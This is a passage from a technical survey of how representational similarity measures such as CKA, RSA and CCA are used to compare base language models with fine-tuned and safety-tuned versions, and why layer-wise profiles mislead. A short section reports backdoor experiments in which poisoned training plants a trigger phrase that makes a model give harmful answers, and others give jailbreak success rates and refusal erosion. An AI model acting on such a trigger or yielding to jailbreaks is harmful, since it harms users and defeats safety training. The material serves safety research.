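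The result is less clear-cut for transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten small translation models, using 75,804 tokens as stimuli, too many for the theorem to apply. On activations taken after the residual addition, the closest match to a language model's residual stream, linear CKA identified the right layer 73.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for CCA with squared correlations and 98.1% for RBF CKA with a suitable bandwidth. The argument for CKA over CCA is therefore strongest when there are few stimuli. The argument for ignoring rotations also concerns separately trained networks, whereas a base model and its tuned version already share their coordinates.

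### How CKA relates to RSA

RSA uses distances and CKA uses dot products, but each determines the other once the data are centred. For any two responses,

$$D_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}.$$

Now double-centre the table $D$: subtract from each entry its row average and its column average, and add back the average of the whole table. In matrix form this is $HDH$. The term $K_{ii}$ is the same all along row $i$, so subtracting the row average removes it, and $K_{jj}$ disappears in the same way with the column average. Only the last term survives, which gives

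$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,HDH = HKH.$$

The right-hand side is the centred similarity table that CKA uses. The factor of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ applies to both models, so it cancels in the cosine. Linear CKA is therefore a form of RSA that takes squared Euclidean distances, double-centres them and compares the results by cosine similarity.

Williams (2024) set out this result in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* and noted that researchers comparing neural representations had apparently overlooked it. A later version, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025), also covers other kernels. RBF CKA, for instance, matches a version of RSA in which distances level off, so that large and very large distances count as nearly the same. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues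 (2020) had earlier reached linear CKA from RSA by correcting for the dependence between distances, in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*.

The methods still differ in how they compare the tables. For the squared distances in the four-prompt example, the Pearson correlation is 0.90, the uncentred cosine is 0.97 and CKA is 0.95. The gaps can be much wider. If one system places three stimuli on a line at 1, −1 and 0, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2, the squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Their uncentred cosine is 1/3, their Pearson correlation is −1, and CKA is 0. Williams shows that for three points in a plane the uncentred cosine never goes below 1/3, so it cannot take values in the lowest third of the scale from 0 to 1.

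CKA also tends to be higher than a correlation between distances. Diedrichsen and colleagues explain that scores of this type reach zero only when neither set of responses linearly predicts anything about the other, and that most models they compare with brain data score close to 1. They suggest comparing every score with that of a null model in which all stimuli are equally far apart. In the four-prompt example, this null model has a CKA of 0.74 with the base model even though it contains no information about which prompts are alike, so 0.95 is less impressive than it first appears.

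### Which principal components count

CKA has another form, which shows what the score mostly depends on. Principal component analysis finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of activations varies, ordered by variance. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the base model's $i$-th component (times a constant) and $u_i$ the list of the stimuli's positions along it, scaled to length 1. Let $\mu_j$ and $w_j$ be the same for the tuned model. Kornblith and colleagues show that

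$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

The term $(u_i\cdot w_j)^2$ is the squared correlation between the stimuli's positions on component $i$ of the base model and component $j$ of the tuned model. CKA computes this term for every pair of components and weights it by the product of their variances. CCA with squared correlations averages the same terms without the weights, as Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) also point out in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*.

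Multiplying the variances makes the weight fall quickly as variance decreases. If a component has a tenth of the largest component's variance in both models, its agreement with its counterpart gets a hundredth of the weight.

In the four-prompt example, the first component mainly separates harmful from ordinary prompts. It accounts for 76% of the variance in the base model and 97% in the tuned model. Agreement between the two models' first components contributes 0.94 of the CKA score of 0.95. The difference between prompts A and B, which fine-tuning left unchanged, contributes 0.003. If fine-tuning had merged A and B at their midpoint, CKA would still have rounded to 0.95.

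Real networks show the same concentration. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image networks that differed only in their starting weights. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, the networks shared only about 10 dimensions, the number of classes they had learned to tell apart.

The weighting can also change which regions or layers look most alike. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain regions with vision and language models using both CKA and Pearson RSA. The two measures correlated at 0.91 across regions, but CKA gave higher scores to an area of visual cortex involved in recognising objects and lower scores to early visual areas. The paper attributes this difference to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

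Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret the formula in terms of what a linear readout can decode. Suppose each stimulus has a target value, and we fit a linear readout to each model's activations to predict these values, with a penalty on large weights. Linear CKA is the normalised agreement between the two readouts, averaged over random targets. Reading from a low-variance direction takes large weights, so such directions contribute little. CCA instead penalises the size of the readout's output, which removes this disadvantage for low-variance directions.

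Random targets give equal weight to every way of labelling the prompts, but a safety researcher cares about a few particular labels. Harvey and colleagues suggest that one could fix the target instead. With "harmful or ordinary" as the target and the same normalisation, the four-prompt example scores 0.99. The score is high because both models' readouts separate the two kinds of prompt, and the normalisation removes any difference in how widely they separate them.

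### Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describe more than thirty measures of representational similarity. Most of the common ones either compare tables of stimuli, like RSA and CKA, or fit a mapping between the units of the two systems, as Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) observe. CCA fits a mapping, and so does orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates or reflects one set of centred responses to bring it as close as possible to the other:

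$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which here measure how strongly the two models vary together along each pair of matched directions. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, point out its similarity to the numerator of CKA, which sums the squares of the same values. Squaring gives more weight to the strongest directions, so weaker ones count for more in Procrustes distance than in CKA.

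In the table, $X$ and $Y$ are centred and have $p$ columns each. $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are $X$ and $Y$ rescaled so that every principal component has the same variance. The last column gives the result for the four-prompt example.

| Measure | Formula | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores all invertible linear maps | Four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2 \,/\, (\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F)$ | Yes | Yes | No | 0.95 |
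| CCA (mean squared correlation) | $\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X\rVert_F^2 \,/\, p$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | $(\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*)^{1/2}$ | Yes | No | No | 4.3 (0 = identical) |
| Procrustes similarity, normalised | $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_* \,/\, (\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F)$ | Yes | Yes | No | 0.92 |

CCA gives a perfect score because four centred prompts span only three dimensions and both models use all three, so the theorem applies. Procrustes similarity is a little lower than CKA. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams prove that it is also the stricter test. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the two models' readouts nearly agree on average, but the distance can be large even when the readouts nearly agree, unless most of the variance lies in a few dimensions.

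Williams and colleagues also show that subtracting CKA from 1 does not give a true distance, because the result for models A and C can exceed the sum of the results for A and B and for B and C. This cannot happen with the angle whose cosine is the CKA score. The angle also makes high scores easier to compare. A CKA of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees and 0.95 to 18 degrees, so measured by angle, 0.99 is nearly half as far from a perfect score as 0.95 is.

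## Why fine-tuning appears to change mainly the top layers

A layer-wise profile plots the similarity between the base and tuned models at each layer. In the most familiar profile, similarity stays close to 1 through most of the network and falls over the last few layers. People tend to treat each point as a measurement of its own layer, which would mean that fine-tuning changed only the last few layers.

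### The BERT study behind the claim

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) provided the best-known support for this reading in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*. They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT base model on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), finding the answer to a question in a passage, and working out the grammatical links between the words of a sentence (dependency parsing).

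Their stimuli were 5,000 random tokens, taken from Wikipedia sentences in the main comparison. They measured the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens within each model, then the Pearson correlation between the two models' sets of similarities. They also pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on every task and averaged the scores, so the profiles do not depend on a single training run.

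All three profiles fell mainly towards the top layers but began to fall at different depths. The entailment model still scored 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The question-answering model stayed close to the base model through layer 7, then dropped steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5, in the lower half of the network.

A similarity score doesn't show whether a change matters for the task, so Merchant and colleagues added two tests. In one, they froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. Entailment accuracy fell significantly only when the freezing reached the last two layers, and question answering suffered only when three or fewer layers could change. Freezing fewer layers was enough to hurt parsing. In the other, they removed the upper layers and fine-tuned what was left. Three layers were enough to come close to full performance on entailment and five on question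 answering, while parsing needed more.

The freezing test measures how many layers need to change, which may be fewer than the number that change in ordinary fine-tuning. BERT could learn entailment with its lower layers frozen, but the truncation test showed that it could also learn it nearly as well with most of its upper layers removed. The task alone therefore doesn't determine where in the network the learning happens.

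Merchant and colleagues also found that the representations of the entailment and question-answering models differed from the base model's much more on text from each model's training domain than on Wikipedia. Probe scores for grammatical and semantic properties fell by less than three points in every fine-tuned model, so most of that information remained.

They concluded that fine-tuning mainly affects the top few layers, but that the effect varies notably between tasks. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) leaves out this variation when it cites the study as showing that fine-tuning mainly modifies BERT's top layers while the lower ones stay stable. It also describes the measure as CKA.

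### Profiles of generative models

Profiles similar to BERT's also appear in larger generative models, even though BERT is a small model that fills in missing words and training it on one labelled task is quite different from training a chatbot. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared published base models with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo2-32B, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94. Converted to angles, these values are 11 and 20 degrees from a perfect score, so the difference at layers up to 56 could be more than half as large as the one at the end.

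They also trained different parts of the network on grade-school maths, and training only the top layers worked poorly. In OLMo2-1B, LoRA confined to the top fifth of the network reached 13.5% accuracy, compared with 19% for LoRA in every layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, LoRA in a single middle segment reached 37.5%, compared with 28% for LoRA in every layer.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that the layers most important to a task were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. It estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to the task, and checked the estimates by disrupting the connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers.

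Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, examined instruction tuning less directly. They trained Llama 2 7B on more than 60 language tasks at once, and a separate control model on each task alone. They then used CKA to compare the controls with both the base model and the multi-task model. The before-and-after comparison, between the base model and the controls, showed the familiar pattern of high similarity in the early layers and a general decline above them. Similarity stayed high for tasks such as sentiment analysis and was low for others, such as translation.

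In layers 1 to 9, the multi-task model was less similar to many of the controls than the base model was. It became highly similar to all of them in layers 10 to 15 and stayed fairly similar in layers 16 to 32. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen call these three groups of layers shared, transition and refinement layers.

The results include no direct comparison between the multi-task model and the base model, but they imply that multi-task training changed the early layers too. The angle whose cosine is the CKA score is a true distance, so if the base model is close to a control at layer 5 and the multi-task model is further from the same control, the base and multi-task models must differ from each other at that layer. This matters for safety-tuned models because developers usually combine safety training with broad instruction tuning.

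Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) found in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* that the most important layers can lie in the middle. They first measured the CKA between each layer and its neighbours within a single model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the representation shifted most between layers 8 and 14 and changed little after layer 15. They then fine-tuned the model further, restored five consecutive layers at a time to their previous weights, and measured the loss on test data.

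Restoring the layers where the representation had originally shifted most gave the highest loss. Across five datasets, the rank correlation between a layer's similarity to its neighbours and the loss was about −0.84 to −0.88. In four other models, it ranged from −0.51 to −0.97.

Freezing the same layers also protected the model against a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes it give harmful answers. After the model was trained on poisoned data, the attack succeeded 35% of the time with no layers frozen, 17.7% with the five least-shifting layers frozen, and 9% with the five most-shifting layers frozen.

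All five of these models had already gone through chat or instruction tuning. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, the correlation was weak, between −0.31 and 0.15. The rule may therefore not apply to the first round of fine-tuning, which is part of any comparison between a base model and its tuned version.

Reinforcement learning seems to disturb representations less than supervised fine-tuning does, at least by one measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model both ways and compared versions with similar accuracy on the new task. They measured each version's similarity to the starting model on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of paragraphs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. They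 report one score for each model, so the scores don't show at what depth the differences arose.

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets, using an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. The size of the change in activations explained 52–55% of the variation in forgetting, while the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' output probabilities on the new task explained 96%. In that experiment, the amount of change inside the network predicted forgetting only moderately well.

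*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports larger changes after reinforcement learning, with cosine similarity between base and tuned representations falling from 0.987 at layer 1 to 0.489 at layer 28. This does not directly contradict "RL's Razor", because rotating or shifting all of one model's vectors together can lower cosine similarity but does not affect CKA.

The paper also measured how far training rotated the direction that separates reasoning from memorisation. That direction changed most around layer 15 and partly recovered in higher layers, so the depth of the largest change depended on the measure used.

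### Why differences accumulate with depth

Changing the weights in layer 2 can alter the representation at every layer above, even if no other weights change, because each block adds its output to the residual stream.

Let $f_\ell$ be the function that block $\ell$ applies to the stream, with a tilde for the tuned model, and let $x^\ell$ stand for the stream at all token positions. The difference after the block is then

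$$\tilde{x}^{\ell+1}-x^{\ell+1} = (\tilde{x}^{\ell}-x^{\ell}) + \left[f_\ell(\tilde{x}^{\ell})-f_\ell(x^{\ell})\right] + \left[\tilde{f}_\ell(\tilde{x}^{\ell})-f_\ell(\tilde{x}^{\ell})\right].$$

The first term is the difference already present in the block's input. The second is the base block's response to that altered input. Only the last term comes from changes to the block's own weights. A similarity score at layer $\ell$ depends on the sum of the three terms, so it cannot separate them.

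A small example shows how misleading this can be. It uses a six-layer model with two ordinary prompts (A and B) and two harmful ones (C and D), and considers only the last token position, where the residual stream has two coordinates. The first coordinate encodes the topic. It is 1 for A and C and −1 for B and D, and no layer changes it. The second coordinate is 0 for all four prompts in the base model.

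Fine-tuning changes only layer 2. Its attention layer now brings in a faint signal from earlier tokens, writing 0.1 into the second coordinate for harmful prompts and −0.1 for ordinary ones. Layers 3 to 6 keep their original weights, and each adds a copy of the second coordinate to itself, doubling the signal. In the base model, that coordinate is zero, so the same layers leave it unchanged.

Suppose another tuned model has changes only in layer 5, which writes 0.8 and −0.8 directly. For a signal of size $s$, linear CKA here reduces to $1/\sqrt{1+s^4}$.

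| After layer | Signal, layer 2 changed | CKA with base | Signal, layer 5 changed | CKA with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.987 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.842 | 0.8 | 0.842 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.364 | 1.6 | 0.364 |

Fine-tuning left the top two layers of the first model unchanged, yet both models' profiles suggest that it changed them. The two profiles differ by barely 0.01 at layer 4. Restoring the base model's weights in layers 5 and 6 would undo the fine-tuning in the second model but have no effect on the first. The largest drop in similarity is at layer 6, even though that layer's weights are the same in all three models.

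Real networks are not this tidy, but a similar rule holds for small differences. *AG-REPA* (2026) writes it out for an audio-generating network with residual layers. A small difference $\delta x^{1}$ after layer 1 reaches layer $L$ as

$$\delta x^{L} = \left[\prod_{i=2}^{L}\left(I + J_i\right)\right]\delta x^{1},$$

where the matrix $J_i$ describes how block $i$'s output responds to small changes in its input, and later blocks multiply from the left. In the example, the factor for the second coordinate is 2 at each of layers 3 to 6, which turns 0.1 into 1.6. Later layers can also shrink a difference. The paper therefore treats the formula as a reason to expect early layers to have a large influence, and not as proof that they always do.

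An experiment in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) comes close to the example. One of its methods trains a table of memories that the network reads at layer 2. After training on maths, the layer outputs had moved by 0% at layer 1, 4% at layer 12, 9% at layer 24, 35% at layer 36 and 36% at layer 48. The change stayed below 10% through layer 25, even though the new material entered at layer 2. In a version with LoRA in every layer, the outputs had moved by 13% at layer 1. The change peaked at 139% at layer 36, then fell to 100% at layer 48 because later blocks partly cancelled it.

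*Attention Saturation and Gradient Suppression at Inflection Layers* (2025) reports that CKA in the upper layers changed by 0.02 to 0.04 when every layer could train, but by only about 0.005 when just the top two could. This suggests that the top layers' own weights were not responsible for most of the change. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the top layers may learn something different when the rest of the network cannot adapt.

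Repeating the measurement does not solve the problem. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports a CKA profile over 150 prompts in which the third-to-last layer diverged most. The profile was almost the same with paraphrased prompts and across three training runs (correlations of 0.99). The paper still classes the result as correlational and treats the layer only as a candidate for where the change occurred. That caution is right, because either tuned model in the example would also give the same profile each time it was measured.

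A profile is therefore cumulative. It can show where a difference becomes large enough to detect with a given score and set of stimuli, but not which weights produced it.

### Other reasons for a late drop

The top layers may really change more because they are closer to the loss. Training works out how to adjust each weight by passing gradients backwards from the output, and Merchant and colleagues suggested that these gradients shrink as they reach lower layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues offer the same explanation for supervised fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned OLMo2-13B, the size of the change in a layer's attention weights rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to just over 0.10 in the last, so the early layers still changed about half as much as the last one.

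However, smaller gradients don't always mean smaller updates. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which removes much of the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every layer, which gives the explanation little support.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined this question in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. After allowing for gradient size, later layers still changed more only for some combinations of architecture and training objective. In Pythia and CodeGen models, whose attention layers and MLPs read the same input in parallel, the pattern held for objectives related to next-token prediction but not for contrastive objectives, which train a model to place related inputs close together.

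How much the upper layers change also depends on the task. In *SliceFine* (2025), CKA with the pretrained model stayed high even in the final layer after training on two paraphrase-detection tasks. It fell in the upper layers after training on sentiment or grammatical acceptability, and fell further when the method allowed larger updates. Each layer's distance from the loss was the same in every case, so distance alone can't explain how much the upper layers change, though a task that needs less learning may also produce smaller gradients throughout the network.

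A drop in similarity at the top layers can also come from a change in the form of the output. Merchant and colleagues noted that BERT's last layer was particularly sensitive to whether the task called for a label or a span of text. In generative models, the last layers turn the representation into a prediction of the next token. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues tried to predict the next token directly from each layer of OLMo2-32B, accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers and then rose to over 60% on MMLU questions. Learning new wording could therefore change these layers much more than it changes what the model knows.

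The robot-control models in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* support this explanation. Four versions with the same kind of output, fine-tuned on different sets of tasks, had CKA scores of 0.973 to 0.992 with one another at layer 31. Switching from discrete action tokens to continuous outputs changed the late layers more than switching tasks did.

Format can also affect a network's middle layers. Liu and colleagues removed the largest principal component from layer 12 of Llama-2-7B-Chat as it answered multiple-choice questions. The content of the answer stayed the same in 87% of cases, and the most common change was to stock phrasing such as an introductory "Sure!". Because CKA gives the most weight to the largest components, a change in how a model opens its replies could lower the score considerably. Safety fine-tuning often makes that kind of change, since refusals tend to begin with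 stock phrases.

### What follows from identical activations

Suppose a base model and its tuned version have identical activations at every token position up to layer $k$ on a given set of stimuli. Later blocks in a standard transformer read only the residual stream, so any difference in the models' outputs on these stimuli must come from weights above layer $k$. If the first difference appears at layer $k+1$, that block's weights must have changed, because it turned the same input into a different output.

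This holds only for the stimuli in the comparison. Fine-tuning may have changed weights below layer $k$ that affect other prompts, such as the weights of a neuron that responds only to certain requests. The activations must also match at every token position, not just the last, because attention in higher layers can bring in differences from earlier positions. A CKA score of 1 doesn't show that they match, since a rotated copy of the activations would get the same score. A score very close to 1 can still leave a difference that matters. In the example, CKA after layer 2 was 0.99995, and the whole effect of fine-tuning grew from the remaining difference.

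Full fine-tuning rarely leaves activations identical at any layer, because it changes weights throughout the network. The clearest exception is a model whose developers froze the lower layers during training, but they already know that those layers stayed the same without measuring similarity.

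## What has been measured in safety-tuned language models

The most direct test of the top-layers claim would be an RSA or CKA profile comparing a base model with a copy that received only safety training. Few if any such profiles have been published. Researchers have mostly started from chat models that already refuse many harmful requests, and measured change in other ways, such as the cosine or Euclidean distance between the two models' activations. *Beyond Fixed Directions*, which tracked cosine similarity during reinforcement learning for reasoning, leaves a full CKA comparison to future work.

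These scores are not interchangeable with CKA, which, as the previous section noted, ignores a shift that moves every prompt's vector the same way.

### Raw activations and sparse features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) gives some of the clearest layer-by-layer figures. Chopra started with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers. Chopra trained all the weights of one copy on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, and trained other copies on grade-school maths, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and calling software tools (only 50 examples for this last task). Chopra then ran each copy on held-out examples of its own task and averaged the cosine similarity between its representations and the starting model's over all token positions.

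Chopra also compared the models through sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Language models seem to represent more features than the residual stream has coordinates. They can do this by giving features directions that are not quite at right angles, as long as few features are active at once. A single coordinate then takes part in many unrelated features and is hard to interpret. An SAE tries to recover the features by rewriting the activation vector $h$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero:

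$$z = \text{JumpReLU}_\tau\big((h-b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. JumpReLU sets an input to zero if it is below a learned threshold $\tau$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The SAE is trained to make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping few features active. The residual stream of Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 coordinates, and the largest SAE that Chopra used has 262,144 features.

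Google had trained these SAEs on the starting model. Chopra kept them fixed, passed both models' activations through them, and compared the resulting feature lists by cosine similarity.

| Training | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 13 | Raw, layer 22 | SAE, layer 7 | SAE, layer 13 | SAE, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Maths | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
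| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

The safety-trained copy's raw activations look almost unchanged, but its SAE features changed considerably, even at layer 7. The SAE's threshold, $\tau$, accounts for some of this difference. If a feature's input rises from just below $\tau$ to just above it, the feature jumps from zero to its full value, although the activation vector has barely moved. Low SAE similarity can therefore result from many small changes that cross the threshold, as well as from a real change in what the model represents. The comparison also assumes that an SAE fitted to the starting model still describes the tuned one.

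At layer 22, the first 400 safety examples produced about four-fifths of the total fall in similarity on both measures.

### Does safety training act unusually early?

Chopra concludes, on weak evidence, that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly disrupts features in the earlier layers. If correct, this would count against the top-layers claim.

To find disrupted features, Chopra subtracted the starting model's activations from the tuned model's and computed the principal components of the differences. Chopra then shifted the starting model's activations by a typical amount along each component and counted the SAE features that switched on or off. For the components that flipped unusually many features, Chopra listed the features involved. The safety run had 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The counts at the same layers were 10 and 20 for maths, 10 and 10 for sentence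 inference, and 10 and 50 for tool calling.

These counts are all multiples of ten because Chopra listed the ten most frequently flipped features for each selected component. The safety run had three selected components at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which gives 30 and 10. The ratio of 3 therefore appears to reflect how many components passed a selection rule, and is weak evidence of how many features safety training altered.

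Even the three components selected at layer 7 may not have caused unusually many flips. To be selected, a component normally had to cause at least 1.5 standard deviations more flips than the layer's average. Chopra considered only as many components as were needed to cover 90% of the variance, and in the safety run the first component at layer 7 covered 89.3% alone. If only three components were considered, none could have passed, because the largest of three numbers is never more than 1.41 standard deviations above their average. When no component passes, the procedure selects the five with the most flips, which here would mean all three.

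The similarity scores don't show an early effect either. At layer 7, the safety run changed the model less than maths or sentence inference did, on both measures. Its change wasn't unusually early in relative terms: the fall in SAE similarity at layer 7 was 35% of the fall at layer 22, compared with 36% for maths and 28% for sentence inference. (The comparison is a little loose, since each copy processed text from its own task.)

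A language model classified the flipped features by their descriptions and labeled only 2 of the 30 at layer 7, and none of the 10 at layer 22, as safety-related.

### How many directions the change takes

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how varied the change in a model's representations was, rather than how large. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, using supervised fine-tuning in one run and DPO in another. The average harmfulness score of its responses to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

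For each layer, they took the activations at the position where the reply begins and fitted the linear map that best predicts the tuned model's vector from the original one, $\tilde{x} \approx Wx + b$. With no change at all, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$ and $b$ would be zero. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $W - I$ measure how strongly the shift acts along each of a set of orthogonal directions. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

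$$k = \min\left\{r : \frac{\sum_{i\le r}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge \tau\right\}.$$

After supervised fine-tuning, $k$ was 1 throughout the first ten of the model's 32 layers, peaked around layer 20, and returned to 1 at the last layer. After DPO, $k$ kept rising through the last layer, which Pan and colleagues tentatively attribute to the model learning more varied outputs from preference pairs.

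They take the low early values as a sign that training neither added nor strengthened directions in those layers, but effective rank cannot establish this. Its calculation divides by the total, so multiplying the whole shift by ten would not change the effective rank. A value of 1 means that the shift, however large, ran along a single direction. The measure also leaves out $b$, the part of the shift that is the same for every prompt.

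Chopra's components show a similar pattern in a different model. After safety training, the first component accounted for 89% of the variance in the differences at layer 7 but 20% at layer 22. The other three tasks showed a similar drop, from 68–79% to 17–33%. The change probably spreads into more directions in deeper layers, whatever the training task.

### Harmful prompts and ordinary prompts

If safety training affected only how a model handles harmful requests, its activations should change on harmful prompts but not on ordinary ones. Mou and colleagues tested this with 400 benign and jailbreak prompts, measuring the Euclidean distance between the original and safety-trained models' activations at the last token. LoRA came closer to that pattern than full fine-tuning did.

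In the same experiments, DPO moved the activations less than supervised fine-tuning did, and it generally improved safety less. Jailbreaks from one test set succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B model 40% of the time. After full fine-tuning on safety data alone, the rate fell to 0.05% with supervised examples and 16% with DPO.

However, a smaller shift did not guarantee less damage. The same DPO training cut the Llama model's MMLU score from 54.5 to 11.8, close to the 9.3 it scored after supervised fine-tuning, while Qwen's score hardly changed.

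*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports another case where the amount of movement did not predict behaviour. It compares two copies of a model whose pretraining differed only in the last 500 million tokens, which were web text for one and safety-related text for the other. During later DPO training, activations in both copies moved an average cosine distance of about 0.019 on harmful prompts and 0.016 on benign ones, but the copy that had seen safety text kept more of its refusals. These figures come from a single training run, and the differences between layers were too unstable to interpret.

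#### The ratio of safety drift to format drift

Zhu and colleagues did use CKA, and theirs is the nearest thing to the missing profile. The training was on reasoning data, though, and it weakened the refusals of models that already had safety training. They computed CKA between each model's activations before and after training, once on 300 harmful prompts and once on 300 ordinary instructions. They then divided one distance by the other at each layer:

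$$r_{\text{CKA}} = \frac{1-\text{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1-\text{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

The idea is that any fine-tuning changes how a model handles instructions and formats its replies, and that this general drift appears on both sets of prompts. A ratio above 1 should therefore indicate change specific to safety. These are some values for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose 36 layers are numbered from 0.

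| Layer | CKA distance, harmful prompts | CKA distance, ordinary prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 2.21 |
| 14 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.87 |
| 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 |
| 30 | 0.407 | 0.332 | 1.22 |
| 35 | 0.541 | 0.528 | 1.02 |

The distances alone show the usual pattern, with the largest change at the last layer. The ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 and fell almost to 1 at the top, where both kinds of prompt changed by similar amounts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 28 layers, the ratio was highest in layers 15 to 19, at 1.25 to 1.50. It was below 1 from layer 21 upwards, meaning those layers changed more on ordinary instructions than on harmful requests.

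The ratio at layer 6 is almost as high as the peak, but it is hard to interpret because it divides one tiny distance by another. Zhu and colleagues warn about this and treat the high values in layers 2 to 11 of the smaller model as noise. They may well be right, since the ratio in the early layers of the larger model varies between 0.82 and 1.33 with no clear pattern. But a small difference in an early layer can grow into a large one later, so it shouldn't be dismissed just because it is small. Resampling the prompts would show whether the early values are stable.

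The two sets of prompts differ in more than harmfulness. If the harmful prompts resemble one another more closely than the ordinary ones do, the same amount of movement in the representations will disturb their relative positions more and lower their CKA further. A ratio above 1 could therefore appear without any change specific to safety. Running the same calculation on a model trained for something unrelated to safety would help rule this out.

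Zhu and colleagues have some evidence that the ratio can be used to find layers that matter. They repeated the reasoning training with a penalty for moving along a "safety direction", the average difference between activations for refusing and complying replies. In the larger model, applying the penalty in layers 15 to 19 cut the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 25% to 11%, slightly below its level before training. Extending the penalty to layer 23 reduced the share only to 19%.

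In the smaller model, penalising the peak layers reduced the harmful share only from 20% to 19%, because the activations still moved along the safety direction in the layers above. The share returned to its original 10% only when the penalty covered layers 19 to 32, so the peak of the ratio was not enough to show where to intervene.

### Separation and change

Many studies of safety in language models report the layers where harmful and harmless inputs come apart. It is easy to mistake these for the layers that safety training changed, but the two measurements compare different things. Let $\mu_h^\ell$ and $\mu_o^\ell$ be a model's average activations at layer $\ell$ on harmful and ordinary prompts. Separation compares prompts within one model, while change compares two models on the same prompt:

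$$\text{separation} = \lVert \mu_h^\ell - \mu_o^\ell \rVert, \qquad \text{change} = \lVert \tilde{x}^\ell - x^\ell \rVert.$$

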